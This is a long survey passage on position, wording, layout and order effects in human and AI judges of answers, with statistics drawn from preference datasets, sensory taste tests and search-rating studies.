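*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the AI developer NVIDIA, describes one of the few sets of human labels with a known gap between how often each answer position wins. Three to five people usually compared each pair of answers. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair. Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The remaining pairs averaged out to no preference.

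Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Labellers may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the answers in the second slot. The labellers' separate helpfulness scores show almost the same gap, with Response 2 ahead on 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 on 33.9%. This doesn't establish which explanation is right, because labellers could see both answers when they scored them, so position could have influenced the scores too.

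Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had a better check for position bias. They asked 33 computer science students to compare 720 pairs of AI answers and, at a different time, to rate each answer on its own. In the comparisons, the students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But the first answers also did better when rated alone, with 23% getting the top rating against 16% of the second answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the gap reflects quality, not position. Without the separate ratings, it would have looked like a bias toward the first answer, about as large as the bias toward the second in HelpSteer2-Preference.

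Wang and colleagues call their gap small next to the position biases of 25% to 75% that others had found in GPT-4 and Claude, but these numbers measure different things. The AI figures come from swap tests, which count the pairs on which a judge favoured the same slot in both orders. A gap between slots counts only the surplus in one direction, because verdicts swayed towards one slot cancel out those swayed towards the other. If the answers in the two slots are equally good, a gap of 5.1 points means that at least 5.1% of verdicts depend on order, but the share could be 30% or more. Averaging three people's verdicts also hides some of their individual inconsistency.

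### Swap tests with people

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a swap test on 75 experienced workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, divided into 25 groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, in both orders, for a total of 2,250 verdicts. The researchers counted how often a worker picked the first slot both times and how often the second, and reported only the larger figure. It was 20% for the workers and 32% for Vicuna, a small open model.

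A person tossing a coin would pick the first slot both times on 25% of pairs and the second slot both times on another 25%, so the 20% does not show that people favour a side. If the unreported figure for the other slot was also close to 20%, the workers were inconsistent but had no overall lean. If it was close to zero, they clearly leaned to one side. In total, the workers contradicted themselves on between 20% and 40% of pairs. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than AI judges on average, but GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 23% of pairs, picking the first slot both times on 17% and the second on 6%. Even in 2023, then, the best AI judge was about as consistent as these workers, or more so.

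*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison, because people and an AI judge received the same pairs of answers and very similar instructions. Native speakers of ten Indian languages compared the answers on their phones and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. Both the people and the judge, GPT-4-32K, kept their verdicts more than 90% of the time on average, and neither noticeably favoured one option.

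However, each human verdict was the majority vote of three people, while each GPT-4-32K verdict was a single judgment. If each person independently picked the better answer 87% of the time, with no position bias, one person would give the same verdict twice 77% of the time, but a majority of three would do so 91% of the time. Individual labellers may therefore have been much less consistent than GPT-4-32K. Voting would not remove a bias that all three shared, so the result is still good evidence that these labellers did not share a strong position bias.

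The pairs may also have been easy to judge, since every model was paired with every other, from GPT-4o down to small models that struggled in all ten languages. AI judges are not always this stable. *FiRE* (2026) tests them on machine translation and reports that, on average, only about 66% of their verdicts on English-to-Chinese translations stayed the same when the order was swapped.

Neither Koo's team nor Watts's showed people the same pair twice in the same order, so some of the human flips must be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of order. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which judges of search results gave a different label to a near-identical copy of a document 15% to 24% of the time.

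### Left and right on a screen

The Microsoft data cover side-by-side comparisons, which are more like AI labelling than a taste test is. In one experiment, 1,000 untrained workers saw two pages of search results that were identical except for the background, which was white on one page and a neon green that made the text hard to read on the other. 32% of workers preferred the green page when it was on the left, and 21% preferred it when it was on the right. If everyone picked a page, the left side won 55.5% of the time across the two orders.

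The effect was much weaker among experienced judges, who gave more than 50,000 labels to about 5,000 pairs and saw each pair five times in each order. Thomas and colleagues report that preference for the left increased by about 2%. This appears to be a relative increase, because their test statistic matches a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. They attribute the weaker effect to experience, though the tasks also differed. They warn that even this smaller bias matters when developers are testing minor changes to a search engine.

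These percentages use the same measure as the position bias scores of the 21 AI judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026. On the corrected scale, those judges chose the favoured slot in between 50% and about 60% of their verdicts. The human results for search pages fall in the same range, but the materials differ too much to show whether people or the AI judges are less biased.

### What live comparison sites do

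On live sites, users vote on answers as they work, and developers have to deal with the effect of position without asking anyone to judge a pair twice. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, and treats the one they accept as the winner. The tool randomises which suggestion is on top. The developers also made the two suggestions look alike, because the usual display would have partly merged the top one with the programmer's own text.

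Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) takes a statistical approach. Users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". The company adds a constant to the Bradley–Terry formula, which in effect accounts for any fixed advantage of the left side. A value of 0.08, for example, would mean that the left answer wins 52% of the time against an equal opponent.

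Datasets built from live votes can misrepresent how position affects people's choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined votes from LMArena and two other sources, randomly assigned the answers in each pair to slots, and had three AI models judge the same pairs. The answer people preferred was in slot B 50% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose slot B more than 60% of the time. Because the slots were assigned after people voted, the human share would be 50% however biased the voters were. Measuring their bias would require a record of where each answer originally appeared.

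### Why a small average can hide large biases

Opposite biases can cancel between people just as they did between foods and household products. For example, two labellers might each judge 100 pairs and be unsure about 40 of them. When unsure, one always picks the answer on the left and the other always picks the one on the right. On the remaining 60 pairs, both pick the better answer, which is on the left in 30 of them. The left side then wins 70% of one labeller's verdicts and 30% of the other's, or 50% overall. Yet swapping the positions of the answers would change which one wins in 40% of all the verdicts. If one answer in each pair really is better, about half of those verdicts are wrong, so about a fifth of all the labels are errors that don't show up in the overall share.

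A moderate average bias can also come from a few strongly biased people. The 11-point swing in the neon-green experiment could mean that every worker leaned slightly to the left, or that 11% of them always clicked the left option and the rest ignored position. Training and quality checks would remove many workers who always click left, which might help explain the much smaller bias among Microsoft's experienced judges.

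Telling these cases apart requires many judgments from each person. With 100 labels, a labeller who chooses the left side 70% of the time stands out, because chance would typically move the share only five points from 50%. Hunt's shoppers each compared a single pair, so their 60.8% could reflect a slight lean in everyone or a fixed habit in about a fifth of them. On Scale AI's live site, about 60% of users had voted on three or fewer comparisons, which is also far too few to measure their individual biases.

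## What do wording, labels and scales do to the verdict?

The wording of the question, the labels on the answers and the rating scale can change a verdict even when the order stays the same. So can a note saying that most people prefer one answer. Researchers can remove or vary these cues without changing either answer. Length, tone, formatting and citations are part of the answer itself and stay with it when the order is swapped, so a swap test cannot detect their influence. If a judge dislikes long answers, the long answer loses in both orders and the flip rate is zero.

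Tone and citations strongly affect the verdicts of the leading AI judges of 2026, while claimed majorities and famous model names have little effect. Question layout also changes the labels people give, though not always in the same direction as it changes AI models' labels.

### What still sways the judges of 2026

Besides swapping the answers, Lukassen and colleagues ran eleven tests on the same judges. Most came from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases by Ye and colleagues. Each test took a pair in which one answer was known to be better and changed one thing. For some tests, GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, padded it with redundant sentences, or invented a source for it. Other tests left the answers alone and changed the text around them, for example by adding that 90% of people prefer one answer.

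The table gives the excess, the number of verdicts per 100 that changed beyond chance.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
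| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Note about an assistant's favourite food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Note about an assistant's identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Note that an assistant is a software engineer | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 |

By the standard used in the swap test, tone biased all five 2026 judges, and so did a citation or padding on the better answer. Claimed majorities and model names didn't count as biases in any of the judges. The note about food, which mentions pasta and French macarons, biased only Gemini 3.8 Flash.

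GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often after it gained padding or a citation, whereas the 2026 judges chose it less often. GPT-4o, the other older judge, also chose answers less often when they had citations. Adding a citation to the better answer lowered that answer's share of these judges' verdicts by 32 to 39 percentage points. Advice to watch for a bias towards long answers may therefore be out of date for the 2026 judges, at least when the extra length is padding.

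The software engineer note is a control. Notes that described an assistant as, for example, Black, female or a refugee changed about as few verdicts as it did. Without the control, a researcher could mistake the effect of adding any sentence for prejudice against a group. The result does not show that the judges treat these groups fairly, since identity rarely appears in real text as a one-line statement.

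The excess understates effects in inconsistent judges, so shifts counted directly from the verdicts can be larger. Those counts are a little less reassuring. Claiming that a majority favoured an answer raised that answer's share of the verdicts by 1 to 9 points, depending on the judge, with the largest rise in Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse answer 10 points more often when it carried a strong model's name and the better answer carried a weak one's.

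Typed decision models, the faster judges that return probabilities instead of text, were more easily swayed by such claims. Claimed majorities biased five of the eight models, and model names biased three. Perplexity Decider and Clef had excesses of 26 and 27 for claimed majorities, compared with 6 for their base model, Qwen3.8-27B.

In the eleventh test, unlike the others, the judge should have changed its verdict, because GPT-4-Turbo had replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense while keeping its correct conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the flaw in about 35 cases per 100 beyond chance, and the 2026 judges missed it in 2 to 10.

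### Why it matters which answer carries the cue

A judge that is biased against a cue makes more mistakes when the better answer has that cue, but can look more accurate when the worse answer has it. The next table shows how often the median 2026 judge chose the better answer.

| Cue | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
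| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |

CALM pads only the worse answer, which the 2026 judges already rejected in 97% of the original pairs. A dislike of padding could therefore correct only the remaining 3% of verdicts, so the judges seem almost immune to padding on this test. Lukassen and colleagues found the bias against padding by padding the better answer as well.

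The rise from 67% to 89% with citations reflects a bias rather than a real improvement. The judge moves away from whichever answer has the citation, which in that test is the worse one. A benchmark that places cues on only one side can therefore hide a bias or make the judge look more skilled than it is.

Pooling both sides also hides how strongly judges react to tone. The median judge changed about 80% of its verdicts when the better answer became angry, about 75% when it became sad or fearful, and 44% when it became cheerful. The same tones on the worse answer changed only 1% or 2%. The overall excess of about 35 points is roughly the average of the two sides.

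### Is a reaction to tone a bias?

Judges may not be wrong to react this way. One angry rewrite of a correct answer to a simple sum begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Judges are told to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy, and many people would find a politer answer more helpful.

Lukassen and colleagues raise the further problem that an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. In the pairs used for the tone test, both answers reach the right result and the better one is mainly clearer and more coherent, so a rewrite may remove the quality that made it better. Only rewrites that changed the tone but not the clarity could show how much of the effect is due to tone. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some had damaged the answer more than others. People have not yet judged the same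 rewrites, so there is no human standard to compare the judges with.

The citations raise a similar doubt. GPT-4-Turbo invented all of them, and some are absurd. In one, Nelson Mandela recites the answer to a question about the life cycle of a bird. Judges may be right to distrust such a source. The experiment does not show whether they would also mark down an answer for citing a real one.

These doubts apply much less to claimed majorities, model names and labels, because they leave the text of both answers unchanged.

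### Letters and rating scales

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested how answer labels affect judges' choices. Across eight AI models from around 2025, judges chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that reduction applies to the average, judges would still choose the favoured answer 54% to 57% of the time. The letter would then account for roughly a third to two-thirds of the excess over 50%, and position or something else would account for the rest. Padolsey reports no margins of error, so this split is only a rough guide.

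The scale can matter even more. One text's average sexism score was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E, with A as the most sexist. Padolsey suggests that models have learned to associate high numbers with good things, as in a five-star review, and so are less likely to give a high number to something bad.

An AI judge can also favour positions within a rubric, the list of descriptions that explains what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this on six models with downloadable weights. Each judge scored the same text ten times, with the five descriptions in a different order each time, so that each description appeared twice in every position. A judge that gave a text the same score every time would therefore choose each position exactly 20% of the time.

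When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the two almost equally often. For most of the judges, the bias was weaker on scales with three or five options than on scales with two or nine.

Rubrics often list several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, and their order also affected the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Padolsey found that one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other criteria as well.

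Such shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues had the judges score four candidate answers to each prompt, and compared scores from the usual rubric order with the average over all ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the material. Some of these changes may reflect ties rather than bias. A single reading gives whole-number scores, so several candidates can easily tie for first, while an average separates them. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall lean, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

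Telling the judge to ignore the order of the rubric made no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the position bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different rubric orders also brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for the strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from averaging over ten, whereas repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

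### Leading words in the question

A question can also name only one of the possible answers. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems that compare two people's time, money or activities, such as the hours each spent on home repairs. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". They then put one of these words in the question or in a sentence beside it. To measure a word's influence, they counted how often the model gave that word as its answer on problems where it was wrong.

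Each of the three words, when it appeared in the prompt, made models more likely to give it as their answer. Models almost never answered "equal" by mistake when the question was neutral, but some did so in up to 94% of possible cases when the prompt contained the word. Larger models were generally less affected, and letting models reason freely before answering reduced the effect. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were doing arithmetic, so the results do not show how far a question such as "Is answer B better?" would shift a current judge's preference. They are still a reason to name both options in the question or neither.

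The information in a question can also mislead. In *FramingQA* (2026), models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when questions mentioned either the correct answer or a wrong one. Even changes that add no information may matter. Yagubyan gave two judges two equivalent sets of instructions, one asking for "an impartial judge" and the other for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" who worked step by step. The majority verdict changed on several of ten questions, but the second set also changed the procedure, so the wording alone may not be responsible.

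### One screen or two

The best evidence on layout with human labellers comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to different layouts and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every layout used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
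|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and people who had to answer each question separately applied more. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

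Question order had a less consistent effect. People labelled more tweets as hate speech when they were asked about hate speech first, but asking about offensive language first raised the share of tweets labelled offensive only when people answered one question for all the tweets before starting the other. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, hate speech made up 46.6% of labels when it came first and 39.3% when it came second.

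The effort an answer takes can also affect the verdict. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) asked people to check labels that supposedly came from an AI system for errors. They corrected fewer labels when reporting an error required them to supply the right value.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) later gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models, including GPT-5.4. They tried 12 designs, varying whether the models answered both questions together, saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and reported their confidence. Each model's labels were very similar when the researchers repeated a design, but less so when they changed it.

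The layout affected the models more than it had affected people. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation across designs of 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. These figures exclude the designs that asked for confidence, which the human experiment had not included. The comparison is not exact, because the designs differed, but each human layout also had a different group of labellers, which should have made the human results vary more.

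Asking people both questions together lowered the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 6.0 points. Asking the models both questions together, with offensive language first, raised that share by 2.7 points. A developer who tests a layout on people cannot assume it will affect an AI judge the same way. Grouping the tweets also raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports mostly small to moderate changes when models answered several questions about a business together instead of separately, though one answer from GPT-4o shifted a lot.

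These experiments concern labels for single texts. If a layout raises every text's score by the same amount, it does not change which text ranks higher. Layout becomes a problem for preference data when it affects some kinds of answer more than others.

### Word lists and the overall question in taste tests

Sensory scientists often give assessors a list of words, such as "sweet", "bitter" and "fresh", and ask them to tick all that apply to a sample. Castura (2009), in *Do panellists donkey vote in sensory Choose-All-That-Apply questions?*, tested whether the order of the words affects which ones people tick. A donkey vote is one cast according to the candidates' order on the ballot. The study had 106 students describe ten orange juices using lists in rotated orders. Putting a word first raised how often it was ticked by 5.9 percentage points in the appearance list, 2.6 in the flavour list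 and 2.8 in the texture list. These gains amounted to about 10% to 20% more ticks.

Rotation spreads this advantage across the words. Researchers can give each person one order for all the products, with different orders for different people, or change the order for each product. Castura and Meyners (2015), in *Best practice recommendations for attribute order in Check-All-That-Apply*, compared these methods with 93 consumers and six breads. Both gave very similar average descriptions, but keeping one order per person made it easier to detect real differences between the breads.

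A constant advantage cancels out when the same person compares two samples. If "sweet" is at the top of someone's list for all six breads, every bread gets the same boost, but if it is at the top for only one, that bread seems sweeter than it should. By the same reasoning, an AI judge scoring two competing answers should use the same rubric order for both and vary the order between prompts.

Sensory questionnaires also ask how much people like the product overall, and the answer may depend on the questions before it. Jefferies, Bastian and Eggett (2015), in *Questionnaire Design*, analysed 11 years of consumer panels. For most types of food, overall scores tended to be lower when the overall question came after the detailed ones. Thinking about specific faults might lower the score, but the researchers compared existing panels without randomizing the question's position, so other differences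 may have contributed. Showing people the full list of attributes before tasting raised the overall score by only 0.10 on a nine-point scale, which is too small to matter in practice.

Asking the overall question first can also introduce bias, because people may adjust their later answers to match it, as Hunt's gum chewers perhaps did. A researcher therefore has to choose which answer to protect from bias, or ask different people in different orders and measure the effect.

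### What blinding and rotation can fix

Sensory laboratories usually label samples with random three-digit numbers, such as 472 and 815, because the letters A and B or the numbers 1 and 2 might suggest a ranking, and a brand name creates expectations. Changing the codes between assessors also prevents the same product from always benefiting from a number that people happen to like. The question should be neutral, such as "Which sample do you prefer?", and should not mention a new recipe or suggest which answer the researcher expects.

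The same methods work on the comparison cues in AI judging. Developers can remove model names and claims about other people's preferences. They cannot remove every label, because the judge has to refer to the answers, but they can use randomly assigned codes. Padolsey's results suggest that codes reduce the lean without eliminating it, so developers still need to rotate the answers' positions. Rotation also suits rubric options and lists of criteria, which always have some order.

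Instructions are a poor substitute. The instruction in Xu's experiment failed, and Padolsey found that telling judges to avoid position bias increased their lean towards the second option by more than five points under one labelling scheme. The same instruction had different effects under other schemes.

Researchers cannot identify a correct rating scale or screen layout by rotating through different versions. They can try several reasonable versions and report how much the results differ, as Reiter and colleagues recommend, but the average is not necessarily the truth because it depends on which versions they included.

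Blinding and rotation do not remove cues in the answer itself. An answer labelled only "472" can still be long, angry or full of citations, and its style may reveal which model wrote it. Researchers cannot separate a judge's taste for such features from its view of quality using the verdicts alone. Food researchers can sometimes mask a feature, for instance by serving samples under red light to hide colour differences. The nearest equivalent for text is to rewrite both answers in the same style, but rewriting can also change how clear or complete an answer is, and it may remove one of the reasons people prefer an answer, such as its calm tone.

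## Does one judgment affect the next?

An earlier judgment can affect the next one if the judge still remembers it or, for an AI judge, if it is in the same prompt. The effect varies widely in size. In a test of grape juice with 540 people, the effect was too small to detect reliably. When small AI models judged 25 items in one prompt, regrouping the items at random changed 11% to 22% of their verdicts on two tasks with many borderline cases.

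### How an earlier item can matter

In a taste test, the senses adapt. A sweet juice makes the tongue less responsive to sweetness, so the next juice tastes less sweet than it would on its own. Earlier answers can also influence a reader, though not by dulling the senses.

Contrast pushes a judgment away from the previous item, so an average answer looks poor after an excellent one. Assimilation, which sensory scientists also call convergence, pulls the judgment towards the previous item, so the same average answer looks better. Judges may also avoid streaks, so someone who has just accepted four applications may hesitate over a fifth, however good it is. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research on this tendency in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Fatigue builds up over a session regardless of what the earlier items were.

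These effects are hard to tell apart. A strong item usually gets a yes, and both contrast and streak avoidance then make another yes less likely. Assimilation makes another yes more likely, so a small average effect can result from two larger effects that partly cancel out.

### Carryover between juices

Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, served three grape juices to 540 people at a university in Louisiana. They chose one good, one medium and one poor juice, which received average overall ratings of 7.4, 6.4 and 3.7 on a nine-point scale. They assigned 90 people to each of the six possible tasting orders, so every juice appeared equally often in each position and directly after each of the others.

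Position had a small effect on taste ratings, which averaged 5.7 in the last position and 5.9 to 6.0 in the first two. It had no clear effect on ratings of colour or overall liking.

To measure carryover, the researchers modelled each rating as the sum of an overall average and effects for the person, the serving order, the position, the current juice and the previous juice. The table shows how much each juice changed the rating of the next one.

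| Previous juice | Colour | Taste | Overall liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Medium | −0.15 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Poor | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

The standard errors are 0.08 or 0.09, so none of these effects is clearly different from zero, and carryover of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. The procedure probably helped keep carryover small, because people had water and crackers, received all three cups at once, and could taste a juice again.

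Another of the paper's models assumes that carryover is proportional to how much people like a juice. For colour, it gives a statistically significant contrast effect equal to about 15% of the juice's own effect, but this result is doubtful. It implies that the good juice lowers the next colour rating by 0.23 points and the poor one raises it by 0.36, and both figures are about four standard errors from those in the table. The published formula also multiplies the effect of the current juice instead of the previous one. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers fitted that formula, the result does not measure carryover.

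Order can also affect whether people can tell two products apart. In *Effects of order of tasting in sensory difference tests* (2009), people compared two very similar apple juices. Each taster received three cups, two of which held the same juice, and picked the one that was stronger in some respect. The researchers varied how tasters rinsed their mouths between cups, and neither of two existing models could account for the results.

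Their new model starts from Thurstone's idea that each sample produces a sensation of varying strength. It adds adaptation, which builds up gradually from cup to cup, and a mental contrast between cups. It predicted differences between individual sets of three cups, which the older models could not. *Comparison of d′ estimates produced by three versions of a duo-trio test* (2010) found that the model also explained results for tomato juice. This check matters because a model with extra components will often fit the data it was built on. If the model is right, rinsing cannot remove all carryover, because part of it comes from the mental contrast.

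### What changes over a labelling session

The Microsoft data on search results show several such effects in people who judge text. In this part of the research, judges saw single web pages in random order and labelled each one on a scale from "bad" to "perfect".

Thomas and colleagues analysed over 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges and found that the first label in a session influenced later ones. After starting with "perfect", judges gave that label 47% more often than expected in the rest of the session, and after starting with "bad", they gave "bad" 9% more often. Labels were most likely to match the first one immediately after it, and the influence faded over about ten labels. Generosity cannot explain this fading, because generous judges would use "perfect" more often throughout the session.

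This is assimilation, but earlier experiments found effects in both directions. In one that Thomas and colleagues review, people who had first seen 20 high-quality documents rated the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than people who had started with poor ones. In another, people who had just seen a "perfect" document were more likely to call the next one "perfect". One possible explanation for assimilation is that people start from their previous judgment and adjust it for the differences they notice. If the differences are hard to see, they adjust too little and the judgments come out too similar.

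As judges worked, their scores also rose by about one point per hour on a 100-point scale, consecutive labels became more alike, and each label took less time. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges assumed a page was adequate instead of checking it. Familiarity raised scores too, by half a point each time a judge saw another page from the same website.

The time of day made a bigger difference. Average scores were up to 3.8 points below the overall mean at night and up to 2.7 points above it during the day, even after the analysis allowed for different judges working at different hours. This effect can distort a comparison much as carryover does, although it does not depend on the previous item. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges label one version's results at night and the other's at noon, the timing alone could determine which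 looks better.

Switching between tasks was associated with slightly worse work. Across more than 300 million small tasks, accuracy on questions with known answers was 0.3% lower for each additional application a judge used in a day. This is only a correlation, and people may switch because they are already doing badly.

None of these figures measures how often a preference between two answers would change. Fatigue changes which answer wins only if it affects the labeller's judgment of the two answers differently, for example when a tired labeller stops checking facts and picks the answer that looks more polished.

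### Can a shared state survive averaging?

In April 2021, one of Microsoft's daily quality scores dropped by almost 1.5 points, although it normally varied by about 0.1. The score came from tens of thousands of labels, so random errors should have averaged out. When the company collected new labels, the score returned to normal. Thomas and colleagues note that a religious festival had begun in several of the countries where labels changed most, but they could not confirm that it was the cause.

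Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that something similar could happen in the preference data used to train AI models. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by letting an answer's score depend on the labeller's state $s$, such as calm or strained. For answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$P_s(y \text{ beats } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(y\mid s)-r(y'\mid s)]}}$$

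where $r(y\mid s)$ is the score of answer $y$ in that state. A state that raises both scores equally cancels out, while one that changes what the labeller values does not. Suppose calm labellers choose the more emotionally reassuring of two answers 50% of the time and strained labellers choose it 70% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from strained people, the reassuring answer wins 58% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not bring the figure back to 50%.

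The formula shows that such a bias could survive averaging, but it does not show that the bias exists. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measured effect. They propose checking models for unusually quick and intense emotional validation, using text measures not yet validated for this purpose. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. Some of them may also compare AI answers, but preference datasets rarely record what a labeller saw earlier, how long they had worked or when they took a break.

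### Fresh calls and shared prompts

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the software puts it in the prompt. An AI judge that receives each comparison in a fresh call therefore has no carryover from earlier comparisons.

Developers often put many items into one prompt or conversation anyway, so that they pay to process the instructions only once. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut processing costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points for most models.

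Three studies from 2026 examine how judging several items in the same prompt affects the verdicts. In all three, each verdict concerns a single item, such as whether to accept a proposal, so the studies do not directly measure carryover between pairwise comparisons. They also do not cover the newest judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

### A model of verdicts in a batch

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three models the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new random order each time. The models read all 30 in one prompt and accepted or rejected them one by one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

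Part of this gap could arise without carryover. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after an accepted proposal the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this could explain up to 3.4 of the 6.4 points. Li and Ding's statistical model avoids the problem by giving every proposal its own quality score. The probability that the judge accepts proposal $v$ at position $j$ of batch $t$ is

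$$P(Y_{tj}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_v+C_{tj})}}$$

$$C_{tj}=u_t+\gamma F_j+\beta_1Y_{t,j-1}+\dots+\beta_KY_{t,j-K}$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the proposal's quality, and $Y$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Each $\beta_k$ is the effect of having accepted the proposal $k$ places earlier. The marker $F_j$ is 1 for the first item and 0 for the others, so $\gamma$ is the effect of coming first. The term $u_t$ is the judge's leniency throughout batch $t$. It varies between batches according to a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Li and Ding chose $K$, the number of earlier verdicts to include, separately for each judge.

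| Estimate | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the previous item ($\beta_1$) | −0.529 | −1.055 |
| Accepted the item two places back ($\beta_2$) | not in the model | −0.380 |
| Accepted the item three places back ($\beta_3$) | not in the model | −0.311 |
| First item in the batch ($\gamma$) | −0.528 | +1.879 |
| Variance between batches ($\sigma_b^2$) | 0.446 | 0.418 |

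After one acceptance, a proposal that would otherwise have an even chance of being accepted has a 37% chance with Gemini and a 26% chance with Claude. After three acceptances in a row, its chance with Claude falls to 15%. If the proposal comes first, Claude's chance of accepting it rises to 87%.

The third judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also less likely to accept a proposal after accepting one. Its leniency varied most between batches, with a variance of 1.173. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would have about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter and about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient.

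The negative effects could come from streak avoidance or from contrast. The formula cannot separate the two because it includes earlier verdicts but not the quality of the earlier proposals. It does predict well. Li and Ding collected 100 new batches, and 34 of the 36 figures they checked about how verdicts followed one another fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals.

The best way to combine the verdicts depends on the question. Li and Ding show that shuffling the order many times and averaging each item's verdicts is enough to find the best single item, provided the top two are far enough apart. A Williams design also makes each item follow every other item equally often. In simulations with six items based on Claude's coefficients, this raised the chance of finding the best one by 1 to 3 percentage points. It made no clear difference with Gemini's coefficients, because Gemini's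 first-item and previous-item effects nearly cancel.

Comparing two groups of items is riskier. Suppose two proposals in one group have quality scores of −3 and +1, and both in the other have −1. The average quality is the same, but the acceptance rates are about 39% and 27%, because the probability of acceptance does not rise linearly with the quality score. In one of Li and Ding's simulations with equal average quality, simple averaging favoured the more varied group 83% of the time after 30 batches and 98% after 150. Acceptance rates are the right measure for finding which group gets more acceptances, but they can mislead someone who wants to compare average quality.

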